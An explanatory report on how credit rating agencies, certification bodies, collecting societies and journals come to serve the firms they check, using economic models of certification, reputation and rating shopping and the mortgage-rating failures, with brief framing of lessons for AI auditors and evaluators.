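# How intermediaries meant to check powerful firms become rent seekers, and what this means for AI auditors, evaluators and data stewards

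## What these intermediaries do and what it means for one to be captured

An intermediary is an organisation that acts for many people in dealings with firms they could not check or bargain with alone. A bond buyer cannot go through the company's accounts, a kettle buyer cannot test the wiring, and a songwriter cannot find every radio station that plays a song and agree a price with each. One organisation can do this work for all of them more cheaply.

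Intermediaries do two different jobs. A representative bargains or collects money for its members, as a trade union or a music collecting society does. A reviewer judges a firm or its products, accounts or conduct for outsiders, as a credit rating agency, an auditor or a testing laboratory does. This report calls the firm being judged the firm under review. Some of these organisations have served people well for decades, but others came to serve the firms they had to check, or their own managers and largest members. Economists and lawyers call this capture, and have argued for more than fifty years about how it happens.

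Most of the evidence comes from four industries. One is credit rating, in which agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Three agencies accounted for 96 percent of the ratings that the US Securities and Exchange Commission counted in 2012 (Inside Mortgage Finance, *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market*, 2012). Agencies now also grade the debt that pays for AI data centres, and GlobalCapital expects this work to test their resolve (*Rating agencies vs AI*).

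Certification bodies check a product or a factory against a written standard and let the maker display a mark if it passes. The best-known American one, Underwriters' Laboratories, dates from 1894. In 2009 it tested almost 90,000 products and authorised its "UL" mark on 20 billion items, according to Jonathan Barnett's *Intermediaries Revisited* (2011).

Music collecting societies license songs in bulk to broadcasters, venues and streaming services and pass the money to writers and publishers. The *Global Collections Report 2025* from CISAC (2025), the societies' international confederation, covers 228 societies in 111 countries. They collected €13.97 billion for creators of all kinds in 2024. Music accounted for €12.59 billion of that, according to the German society GEMA (2025).

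Scholarly journals fit the pattern least well. A journal reviews papers for readers who cannot check every result themselves. Other researchers do most of the reviewing, usually unpaid, and the publisher then sells the reviewed papers back to the universities where the authors and referees work.

People now propose similar intermediaries for AI. AI evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test what a model can do and how it behaves. AI auditors would check the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable models, using what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "deep, secure access to non-public information". Data stewards would control or license data on behalf of the people it comes from, much as a collecting society does with songs. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification could become as ordinary a mark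 of credibility as the financial audit. However, AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under the main American proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers.

### Why reviewers exist, and why anyone believes them

The economist George Akerlof explained the need for reviewers using the example of used cars. Suppose half the cars of some model are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and buyers cannot tell which is which. A sensible buyer offers no more than the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the share of bad cars on sale rises and offers fall further. A mechanic whom both sides trust solves this problem by inspecting the cars for a fee.

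Some reviewers can block misconduct as well as report it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold someone liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from. The paper focuses on gatekeepers, private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, if a company cannot sell shares without an accountant's signature on its accounts, the accountant can stop the sale by refusing to sign. A gatekeeper's power depends on how badly the firm needs its cooperation, so an accountant conducting a legally required audit has more power over a company than a consumer magazine that gives it a poor review.

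*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) gives reputation as the usual reason a gatekeeper would turn away a paying client. An auditor with 200 clients gains little by helping one of them cheat, and risks losing the other 199. The legal scholar John Coffee calls auditors, securities analysts and similar professionals "reputational intermediaries" because they use their reputations to vouch for information that investors cannot easily verify.

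Langenbucher lists several well-known weaknesses in this answer. Outsiders often cannot tell, even afterwards, that a gatekeeper failed. One client's fees can matter more than the gatekeeper's reputation with everyone else, particularly if an auditor also sells that client consulting. A partner near retirement or a firm near the end of its life has less future business to protect. The law can also unintentionally weaken the incentive. Coffee, in *Understanding Enron*, argues that during the 1990s the expected legal cost of going along with a client's misconduct fell while the expected benefit rose, and that as a result companies managed their earnings more and had to restate them more often.

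### Why representatives exist

Representatives solve a problem of power more than of information. The standard account is a chapter of John Kenneth Galbraith's *American Capitalism* (1952), reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). Economists had always looked to competitors to restrain a powerful firm, since a firm that overcharges loses customers to its rivals. Galbraith looked instead to the firm's customers, suppliers and workers. Where a few firms dominate, these groups have a reason to organise against them, and also a reward for doing so, because they can win a share of the monopoly profits. Galbraith called the result countervailing power.

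Galbraith's main example was the American steel industry, where he argued that the companies' own power brought the steelworkers' union into being. In the early 1920s steelworkers still worked twelve-hour days and seventy-two-hour weeks. A steel buyer could go to another mill, but most workers could not move and needed work. The pattern across industries fits his argument reasonably well. Unions were strongest in cars, steel and rubber, where a few corporations dominated, and almost absent from farming, where most employers had no market power to share. California's large farmers did have power over their workers, and organisers kept trying to unionise farms there, which also supports the argument.

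Galbraith extended the idea of countervailing power to retail chains, which pushed down manufacturers' prices on behalf of shoppers who had not joined any organization. In Scandinavia, consumers' cooperatives did the same. Galbraith acknowledged some of the theory's limits. Small housebuilders never gained leverage over their suppliers, and countervailing power fails during inflation, when sellers have plenty of other customers. He later admitted to having carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

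Competition is an important and easily missed reason that intermediaries pass on what they win. A retail chain passes on its savings because almost anyone can open a shop, and a chain that kept the savings would lose its customers to one that passed them on. A representative without rivals is under no such pressure, so it may bargain just as hard but keep more of what it wins. It may also come to prefer that the firm it bargains with stay large, because a share of a monopolist's profits can be worth more to it than an end to the monopoly.

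### Rent, rent seeking and capture

In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep someone supplying a service. Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, gives the example of someone who earns $150,000 in a job but would stay in it for $130,000. The extra $20,000 is rent. The kind of rent that matters here comes from a protected position, such as a legal monopoly, an official licence, or a reputation that a newcomer would need decades to match.

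Until the 1960s economists thought such income did little harm to the economy. A monopolist's overcharge moved money from buyers to the seller, and economists counted as waste only the purchases that the high price discouraged. Two estimates put that waste at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product in the United States, very little for something economists had denounced for generations. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Gordon Tullock (2003) recalls his 1967 explanation of why the estimates were so low. Suppose a firm can earn $100 in monopoly profit by spending $99 to get rid of its rivals. It will do so, and its books will show a profit of only $1. The monopoly will look harmless, although the firm has spent $99 on something that gave customers nothing.

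Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) named rent seeking and estimated the value of rents in countries whose governments rationed import licences. Where officials allocated licences by factory size, owners had reason to build capacity they did not need. Where officials used their own judgement, firms moved to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. Krueger put the value of rents in India in 1964 at 7.3 percent of national income, and the value of import licences alone in Turkey in 1968 at about 15 percent of national product. These figures do not measure how much people spent pursuing the rents, and Econlib notes that Tullock later thought this spending was not very large in democracies.

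Krueger also observed that most people do not see themselves as rent seekers, because rent seeking is one part of an ordinary business. The same is probably true inside intermediaries. The director of a certification body who lobbies to make its mark compulsory may sincerely believe in it.

Econlib limits the term "rent seeking" to seeking favours from government. A wider definition is more useful for intermediaries. In this report, rent seeking means spending effort to gain or defend protected income instead of providing a better service, whether the protection comes from the state, a contract or members who have no alternative.

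The idea of capture comes from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, contrary to the belief that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Industries often want the state to keep out newcomers more than they want a cash subsidy, which would attract new firms to share it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

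Stigler's best example is a rule on truck weights. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. The railways' interests can explain this rule, since only trucks running between stations competed with them, but road safety cannot. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where longer railway hauls made trucks less of a threat, where more farmers owned trucks, and where roads were better.

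ProMarket (2021), an economics magazine, traces the mechanism of capture to Mancur Olson's work on groups, which holds that a few producers with a great deal at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on Stigler's article that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture". A generally admiring essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, though Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

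Stigler was writing about governments, which can coerce, while private reviewers and representatives usually cannot. But they face the same imbalance between a few parties with large stakes and many with small ones. The firm under review talks to its reviewer every week and cares intensely about the verdict, while each investor or shopper who relies on that verdict has a small stake and no contact with the reviewer. Inside a representative body, a full-time manager or a very large member has the same advantage over thousands of small members. An intermediary is captured when it serves the firm it should check, or its own insiders, instead of the people it acts for.

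### Overcharging and going easy

Capture produces two different failures. The first is overcharging the people the intermediary serves. Imagine a collecting society that brings in €100 for its songwriters and keeps €40 for salaries and offices when €10 would cover the work. It may overcharge them this way even if it bargains hard with every broadcaster in the country. Real societies can run on much less. The French society SACEM reported costs of 9.8 percent of revenue for 2025, according to *SACEM celebrated 175th anniversary with record collections* in Creative Industries News.

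The second failure is to go easy on the firm under review. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, hid its losses in separate entities that it kept off its balance sheet. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen did not stop this, and the credit rating agencies recognised that Enron was insolvent later than the market did, as Barnett recounts. Investors' losses had nothing to do with the price of an audit. A reviewer can charge very little and still pass bad accounts, and a low fee may be how it keeps the client.

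The distinction matters for reform because fixing one failure can worsen the other. Capping a reviewer's income might reduce overcharging, but a reviewer that earns more than it needs also has more to lose from a scandal. Barnett warns that regulators who remove this "rent cushion" may remove the reason to be careful. Barnett also argues that the same protected income lets an established certifier cut corners a little, up to the point where its users would find it worth leaving.

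### How far the famous cases can be trusted

Textbooks cover Enron because it failed. Coffee's later book, *Gatekeepers*, sets out to explain why watchdogs "did not bark", so it has little reason to dwell on those that did their job. Coffee had earlier conceded that Enron was an oddity and could not by itself prove any systematic failure. Galbraith made a similar point about critics who collected exceptions to countervailing power, writing that by their method one could deny the existence of competition "by finding one monopoly".

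Barnett concludes from the savings and loan frauds, the collapse of the bank BCCI, Enron, WorldCom and the 2008 crisis that certification failures happen too regularly to be surprising. Yet certification keeps growing, and certifiers that run as non-profits or under similar restrictions appear to fail less often, though Barnett does not think this observation alone justifies requiring that form. Calculating how often certifiers fail would mean counting their sound verdicts as well as their failures, and sound verdicts rarely get any attention. Credit ratings come closest to allowing this calculation, because a bond either defaults or does not.

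## The economics of selling a seal of approval

Default records can show how often a rater was wrong but not why, because an unlucky rater, a careless one and a dishonest one may all give a good grade to the same bad bond. Economists have tried to work out the reasons with small models of a reviewer that sells its verdicts and cares only about profit. Real reviewers are more complicated, and many of the people in them want to do the job well, but the models show how a seal of approval can become nearly worthless without anyone taking a bribe.

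### Charging for a seal that everyone gets

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a reviewer that can discover a product's quality and then chooses how much of what it learns to reveal.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to buyers. Sellers know what their own products are worth, but buyers do not. Buyers compete with each other, so they pay what they expect a product to be worth on average. A seller has no use for an unsold product. A single reviewer can test any product perfectly at no cost. Before any seller arrives, it announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and it keeps to both.

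Suppose every product sells for $50 without a reviewer. A reviewer then offers a seal to every seller who pays, whatever the test finds. If all sellers buy one, buyers still expect a product with a seal to be average and pay $50 for it. They would assume the worst about a product without a seal and offer nothing. A seal is therefore worth $50 to each seller, and the reviewer can charge just under that. Buyers learn nothing and pay the same price as before, while nearly all of the sellers' income goes to the reviewer as rent.

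A reviewer that published exact scores would earn much less. If it charges $25, owners of poor products will not pay to have a low score published, so buyers expect a product without a score to be worth the average of those that stay out. If every product worth less than $50 stays out, that average is $25. The owner of a product worth $60 keeps $35 after paying the fee, more than the $25 it would sell for without a score. The owner of a product worth $40 would keep only $15, so he stays out. Half the sellers buy a score, and the reviewer earns $12.50 per seller in the market. A fee of $20 or $30 would bring in only $12 per seller.

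A certifier earns more from a demanding pass mark than from exact scores, but much less than from passing everyone. If only products above 60 pass, those with the seal are worth $80 on average and the rest $30. The seal still adds $50 to the price, but only 40 percent of sellers can get it.

| What the reviewer publishes | Fee | Sellers who buy | Income per seller in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
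| A seal for everyone | just under $50 | all | about $50 |
| A seal for quality above 60 | just under $50 | 40 percent | about $20 |
| An exact score | $25 | 50 percent | $12.50 |

In Lizzeri's general result, the reviewer reveals only whether quality is above a minimal standard. No product in the example is worth less than nothing, so they all pass. If quality ran from −20 to 100, with harmful products below zero, the reviewer would fail the one in six that are harmful and pass the rest. A safety mark with a low bar similarly keeps dangerous kettles off the shelf but doesn't help shoppers tell which of the safe ones are good.

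The result depends heavily on what buyers think of a product without a seal. If no seller bought one, buyers would see a product without a seal as ordinary and pay $50 for it, so no seller would have a reason to start buying seals. A new certifier therefore struggles to sell seals, while an established one can charge a lot because buyers have become suspicious of products without its seal.

The assumption that quality is fixed also matters. If sellers can choose how good to make their products, and buyers cannot tell the difference, nobody will spend money on quality and there will be little value for the reviewer to take a share of. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that when sellers choose quality, a profit-seeking reviewer does improve buyers' information. Quality rises as a result, though not as far as it would if buyers had full information.

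A vague seal also does not prove that the reviewer is exploiting anyone. *Coarse Grades* defends vague seals, arguing that they persuade more firms to take part. The paper notes that Underwriters' Laboratories usually keeps exact test results confidential. It also contrasts two American energy labels, the voluntary Energy Star, which shows only that an appliance meets a standard, and the compulsory EnergyGuide, which gives exact figures.

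The same example shows how vague grades can help buyers. Suppose the test really costs $25 and a non-profit reviewer charges exactly that. With exact scores, the owner of a product worth $40 won't pay for a review. But suppose the reviewer gives every product between 40 and 60 a single grade, "B", and publishes exact scores only above 60. A B product sells for $50 and an ungraded product now sells for $20, so the owner of the $40 product will pay. The share of products about which buyers know almost nothing falls from 50 to 40 percent. A vague seal is suspicious when the reviewer keeps it vague because that earns more.

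Later theoretical work has found the same conflict between profit and information in other settings. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) studies a market in which a seller's cost of parting with the product may depend on its quality. The certifier's most profitable scheme leaves some sellers uninformed about their own products, and the market learns only part of the truth. Buyers would learn more under a scheme designed for transparency.

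Lizzeri's remedy is competition, which can lead to full disclosure. If a rival offers exact scores for $5, the owner of a product worth $90 can keep $85 instead of almost nothing, and so switches. Owners of other good products switch too, which lowers the average quality of products still carrying the old seal and gives the next-best sellers a reason to follow. At $5 a score, only products worth less than $10 remain unscored. As competition pushes the fee towards zero, almost every product's quality becomes public.

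### What a good reputation is worth

A reviewer that gives everyone a seal is still honest if it announced that rule in advance. But many reviewers cannot bind themselves to an announced rule. A rating agency promises careful judgement, and outsiders cannot see whether a particular grade was its honest opinion. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) therefore assumes that rating agencies follow no binding rule and that only their reputation keeps them honest.

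A reviewer profits from honesty only if the expected loss from a false pass is greater than the gain. The expected loss is the chance of exposure multiplied by the value of the future business that exposure would destroy. Suppose a false pass brings in $10 million, outsiders discover 5 percent of false passes, and discovery would cost the reviewer $100 million in future business. The expected loss is $5 million, so cheating pays. Honesty would pay if the chance of exposure were above 10 percent or the future business were worth more than $200 million.

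A dishonest reviewer is exposed only if the product fails and outsiders then work out that the reviewer knew better. If one bad product in ten fails visibly, and outsiders can trace half of those failures to a dishonest verdict, the chance of exposure is 5 percent. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default, which they admit is somewhat extreme. Real investors find this harder, so real reviewers have less to fear than those in the model.

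*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests rating agencies' claim that they would never risk their reputation by being lax. In its model, as Lo (2012) explains in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, some agencies always tell the truth and others lie when it is profitable. Investors cannot tell which kind they are dealing with. An agency's reputation is the probability investors assign to its being honest, and one discovered lie destroys it.

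Mathis and colleagues found that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If the reviewer above also had ordinary work worth $200 million, a scandal would cost it that as well. The expected loss would rise from $5 million to $15 million, making honesty the more profitable choice.

A rating agency that earns much of its income from complex products is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time. This is because a pass from a trusted agency is worth more to the firm that buys it, while one more honest rating adds little to a reputation that is already nearly perfect. Bolton and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which an agency builds its reputation through accuracy and later profits from it by inflating ratings.

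A reviewer's temptation to cheat also changes with the economy. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, list several things that affect the value of reputation, including fees, default rates, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. In a boom, few products fail, so a reviewer who cheats is less likely to be caught, and fees may be high. Towards the end of a boom, a reviewer can also expect less business in future. Together, these changes could make cheating profitable for a reviewer that was honest a few years earlier, even if its staff and methods had stayed the same. Bolton and colleagues add that a reviewer is more likely to be generous to a client that brings it large or repeated business.

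This formalizes some of the weaknesses Langenbucher lists, such as a dominant client or a partner near retirement, and Barnett's worry about removing the rent cushion.

Earning rent does not guarantee honesty, however, because some rents survive a scandal. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, survey the regulatory licence view, a rival explanation of why firms buy ratings. If the law makes a bond cheaper to hold when an approved agency rates it highly, firms will pay for the rating whether or not anyone believes it. The reviewer in the example might then lose only $20 million of its $100 million after a scandal, which cuts its expected loss to $1 million.

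Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that reputation keeps ratings sound even when the rated firm pays for them. They attribute distortions to firms' freedom to keep a rating private and to regulators' reliance on ratings. Their argument conflicts with that of Mathis and colleagues about how strongly reputation constrains rating agencies, but both leave open the possibility that honest ratings mislead buyers because some are never published.

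### Shopping for a verdict

A seller can get a bad product approved by shopping among reviewers, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose each reviewer wrongly passes a bad product 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the seller tries three reviewers, the chance that all three catch the problem is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent. The seller's chance of getting a pass therefore rises from 20 percent with one reviewer to 48.8 percent with three. It then publishes the pass and keeps quiet about the other reviews.

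A seal is less reliable for buyers when sellers can try several reviewers. Suppose half of all products are good, good products always pass, and each reviewer independently passes a bad product one time in five. If each seller gets one try, a sixth of the products with a seal are bad. If sellers of bad products can try up to three reviewers, the share rises to about a third.

Yet the same three reviewers can also be very useful. A good product can get all three passes, while a bad one does so only 0.8 percent of the time, so a buyer who insisted on three passes would hardly ever buy a bad product. Shopping lets through 48.8 percent of bad products when buyers take a single seal at face value and don't notice that the other two verdicts are missing.

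Shopping for a favourable review also works only if reviewers disagree. Three reviewers with the same data and the same method would make the same mistakes, so the seller would gain nothing from a second opinion. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) use this to explain why ratings had only recently become inflated, even though bond issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They argue that the assets had become more complex, which made ratings more likely to differ.

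Suppose a simple bond is worth $50 and three unbiased estimates of its value are $49, $50 and $51. The issuer gains only $1 by publishing the highest. For a complex asset also worth $50, the estimates might be $30, $50 and $70, and the issuer gains $20 by publishing the highest. The estimates are right on average in both cases, but the published one is much too high for the complex asset.

### Whether competition helps

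Bolton and colleagues combine shopping and dishonesty in one model. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rating agency receives an imperfect signal of its quality. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer decides whether to buy and publish it. Some investors are sophisticated and allow for the conflict of interest, while others are trusting and believe whatever rating they see. Bolton and colleagues suggest that pension fund managers might be trusting because their pay depends only slightly on how the investment turns out.

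In this model, one honest agency does more good than two. When two honest agencies disagree, the issuer publishes only the good rating and may set a price that only trusting investors will pay. Those investors buy too much, while sophisticated investors pass up an investment that would have been worth buying at a lower price. If the agencies inflate their ratings, one agency is as bad as two, and the market would do better with none.

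Competition can sometimes make rating agencies honest when a sole agency would lie, and two honest agencies are still better than one dishonest one. A second good rating adds less to the price than the first, so each of two agencies gains less from lying than a sole agency would. This helps only when there are few trusting investors and the second rating adds little information. Bolton and colleagues also tried a two-period version in which the value of reputation comes from future profits. In that version, competition reduces the reward for lying and the value of reputation in the same proportion, so the advantage disappears.

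Lo reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that firms shop for ratings or that investors are gullible. A sole agency makes most of its profit from rating good firms. If a rival appears, both cut their fees to attract those firms, and a good reputation becomes less valuable. The fee for a false pass does not fall in the same way. Lo calls a bad firm a hot potato because any agency that takes its money risks its own reputation, so rivals have no reason to undercut each other for the business. For example, competition might leave the gain from a false pass at $10 million but cut the business at stake from $300 million to $120 million. At a 5 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss would fall from $15 million to $6 million, which is less than the gain, so an honest agency would have a reason to start lying.

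These results are consistent with Lizzeri's, because his model rules out the problems that produce them. His reviewers test perfectly, so a seller who goes to another honest reviewer gets the same answer. They always follow the rules they announce, so their reputation is never at stake. Buyers also draw the right conclusion when a verdict is missing. Competition can therefore change only how much reviewers disclose, and it leads them to disclose more. Where reviewers make mistakes, can lie, or sell to firms whose customers believe any seal, competition can reduce the accuracy of the verdicts that buyers see.

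Competition between sellers can also improve quality in models where reputation matters. Lo mentions one such model, by Hörner in 2002, in which this happens because customers who lose trust in one seller can go to another. That mechanism is weaker when the firm under review chooses and pays the reviewer, since the people who lose trust are not the ones who hire it. A bondholder who stops trusting one rating agency cannot make the issuer use another, although if enough bondholders lost trust, the agency's rating could become worth less to the issuer.

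If this is right, the number of reviewers matters less than who sees their verdicts and when they are paid. Bolton and colleagues calculate that requiring an issuer to buy ratings from both agencies would work better than letting it choose, since neither agency could lose the sale by being honest and investors would see both ratings. Making issuers pay before they know the result would remove the reward for inflating a rating, but issuers could still hide a bad rating unless the agency had to publish it. An agency paid in advance may also skimp on analysis, so someone would have to check its methods.

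Theory alone cannot show how strong each effect is. Jeon and Lovo found evidence on both sides in studies of real rating agencies, including a case in which a new entrant applied stricter standards than the established agency.

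## Payment by the firm being judged: credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade debt from AAA, the safest, down to C. Investors call debt rated BBB− or higher "investment grade" and anything lower "junk". John Moody began publishing bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors in manuals. Those investors wanted to avoid bad bonds, so an agency had little reason to overrate a borrower's debt, but today the borrower usually pays for the rating.

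### From manuals to issuer fees

The rating business went into a long decline after 1929, because the agencies had done badly at anticipating the fall in bond prices. Moody's started charging issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds, in 1970. Standard & Poor's, or S&P, followed in 1974, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*

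Nobody knows for certain why the rating agencies switched from charging subscribers to charging issuers. An online explainer, *How do the rating agencies earn their living?*, lists fast photocopiers among the likely reasons. One subscriber with a copier could supply a whole office with ratings, but an issuer could not get its bond rated without paying.

Government rules also gave issuers a reason to pay for ratings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, describes American laws that limit how much junk debt banks, insurers and pension funds can hold, or make them set aside more capital against it. Suppose a company wants to borrow $500 million and would pay 5 percent interest with an investment-grade rating and 6 percent without one, because the rules would shut out many buyers. The rating saves it $5 million a year, the value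 of what the law professor Frank Partnoy calls a "regulatory license".

Only agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised could sell this licence. For years the SEC recognised just three, with no legal definition of what qualified an agency. Congress supplied a definition in 2006, and by 2008 the SEC recognised ten agencies. But the 2006 law also barred the SEC from regulating the agencies' methods. The rules guaranteed demand for ratings without requiring them to be accurate. By the SEC's count in January 2011, agencies that charged issuers had produced 99 percent of outstanding ratings.

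### How one mortgage deal got its AAA

The agencies' worst failures were in rating mortgage debt. To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after every tranche below it is wiped out. If an agency's model shows that the lower 30 percent of the security would absorb the likely losses, the bank can sell the other 70 percent as AAA, even if many of the borrowers have poor credit.

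A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, repeats the process. A bank might collect BBB tranches from 100 mortgage pools and divide them into new tranches, many of them rated AAA. The agencies' CDO models took the existing ratings on the BBB tranches as given instead of re-examining the home loans, so any error in those ratings passed into the new ones.

The bank chose which agencies to use. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that bankers had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. If the bank and an agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another.

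The Senate subcommittee examined Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, a $1.5 billion deal that the Swiss bank UBS asked S&P and Moody's to rate in early 2007. S&P had reason to worry about losing UBS's business. In 2006, a UBS banker who had heard that S&P was planning a stricter model warned a senior manager there that the new model might force the bank to use only Moody's and Fitch, the third large agency.

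On 30 March an S&P analyst complained that UBS wanted to close the deal in ten days but would not cooperate. Its banker had refused for the third time to model the cash flows by S&P's rules. A few days later a senior director at S&P wrote that he saw no reason to tolerate this, adding, "Deals likely not to perform." The analysts carried on, and their model showed one tranche missing its BBB rating by a hundredth of a percentage point, even though they had left out some fees and had not applied any stress tests. After another day's work an analyst reported finding a mistake in the model that had counted against the deal, and the deal passed once the mistake was corrected.

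The mistake may have been real, but analysts who recheck a model only when a deal fails will find the errors that hurt the client and miss the ones that help. Over hundreds of deals, this habit can inflate ratings even if no analyst gives a rating they believe is wrong.

On 10 April S&P gave investment-grade ratings to eight of Vertical's nine tranches, including AAA for the top three. Moody's gave similar ratings. In October Moody's cut all but one tranche to junk, and the CDO went into liquidation in 2008. Citigroup lost a $15 million investment in an AAA tranche within six months, according to HousingWire's *Citigroup loses $15M due to ‘crap’ CDO*. The word "crap" comes from internal UBS emails about Vertical, which a hedge fund found when it sued the bank.

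Vertical failed unusually fast, but most deals like it ended badly. In 2006 and 2007 the agencies gave AAA ratings to securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. By 2010 they had cut more than 90 percent of those securities to junk.

### Market share

Rating these deals had become a large business. S&P charged between $40,000 and $135,000 to rate a mortgage-backed security and up to $750,000 for a CDO. Its revenue from the two products rose from $64 million in 2002 to $265 million in 2006, and the combined revenue of the three big agencies doubled between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion.

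Managers at S&P and Moody's tracked their share of deals closely, and analysts knew it. In 2004 S&P lost a large mortgage deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho after asking for at least 10 percent more protection against losses than Moody's did. One S&P employee wrote that they had to address the problem before future deals. At Moody's, an analyst named Richard Michalek had a reputation among bankers for making too many comments on deal documents. He testified to the Senate subcommittee that his new boss, after meeting the banks, asked him why he should not be fired.

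In an October 2007 memo, Moody's chief credit officer wrote that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades. Investors who already own a bond lose money when an agency downgrades it.

Investigators selected emails and testimony like these, so they may not be typical. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct in a narrow sense, since an SEC search of more than two million emails had found only a few embarrassing ones. Griffin, Tang and other economists have looked for the effect of payment in the ratings themselves.

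### What happened when the payer changed

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors were paying S&P. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

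S&P's ratings rose only for bonds on which it could expect higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit. This makes an innocent explanation less likely, since a general change in S&P's standards should have raised its ratings on other bonds too.

However, the comparison does not show which agency was right before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) checked ratings against later defaults and found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely relative to agencies that investors paid. If so, S&P's earlier ratings were too harsh. One possible reason for the improvement is that issuers were more willing to share information with an agency they had hired. Higher ratings are a problem only if they are inaccurate, and the evidence that they were inaccurate for corporate bonds in the 1970s is weak.

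Competition between agencies seems to have done more damage to corporate ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011, cited in Badoer, Demiroglu and James, *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*) tested the effect of competition using the growth of Fitch, whose market share rose faster in some industries than in others. Where it rose most, ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous and predicted default less well. This fits the models in which competition makes a good reputation less valuable.

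### Overruling the model

Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) offer a more direct test, because researchers could compare an agency's published ratings with its model's results. Griffin and Tang obtained one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The agency made the AAA portion larger than its model implied in 84 percent of the deals. On average, the difference was 12.1 percent of the whole deal.

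The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the deals that did worst on the model. In the bottom fifth of CDOs, the model's results supported rating 42.6 percent of the deal AAA, but the agency allowed 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, the agency made almost no adjustment.

Griffin and Tang found that experienced managers, insurance and extra collateral could not explain the adjustments. They tested these factors because analysts are supposed to use their judgement, and a good analyst might know something that a model leaves out. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, whereas good judgement should have produced the opposite.

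The agency also used a looser standard than the one it reported. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met its stated limit on the probability of default. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and this limit, its AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and worth about a fifth less. The main findings on adjustments held in the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012).

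A related paper, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, compared AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P with those rated by only one. If issuers were simply choosing the more favorable of two independent ratings, those with both ratings should have been safer. Investors paid extra for tranches with both ratings, but those tranches defaulted more often. The paper also found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which makes a second rating less useful as a check.

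Efing and Hau (2015) studied securities backed by mortgages and other loans and found that agencies also gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, after allowing for differences in credit risk. Bolton and colleagues had expected this.

### The case for the agencies

The agencies' best defence is their record on ordinary corporate bonds, which held up far better in the crisis than their ratings of mortgage securities. The issuer paid in both markets, so payment alone cannot explain why the mortgage ratings failed. Most companies sell bonds only occasionally, and agencies have decades of corporate defaults to learn from. A handful of investment banks arranged most mortgage deals, so they could threaten to take dozens of deals elsewhere at once. They could also keep redesigning a deal until it just qualified for the rating they wanted.

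Some of the models' flaws had little to do with any single client. Most of the data on subprime loans came from years when house prices were rising. A former Moody's manager compared this to forecasting Hawaii's weather from a century of records in Antarctica. The agencies also underestimated how likely mortgage securities were to default together. S&P had set the likelihood at 40 out of 100, and the former head of its CDO group told the Senate subcommittee that it should have been 80 or 90.

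That mistake matters greatly for a CDO. Suppose a CDO holds 100 securities, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming worthless. If they fail independently, the chance that more than 30 fail is practically zero, so a tranche that loses money only after 30 failures is extremely safe. If they all fail together because house prices fall everywhere, the same tranche has a 5 percent chance of losing everything.

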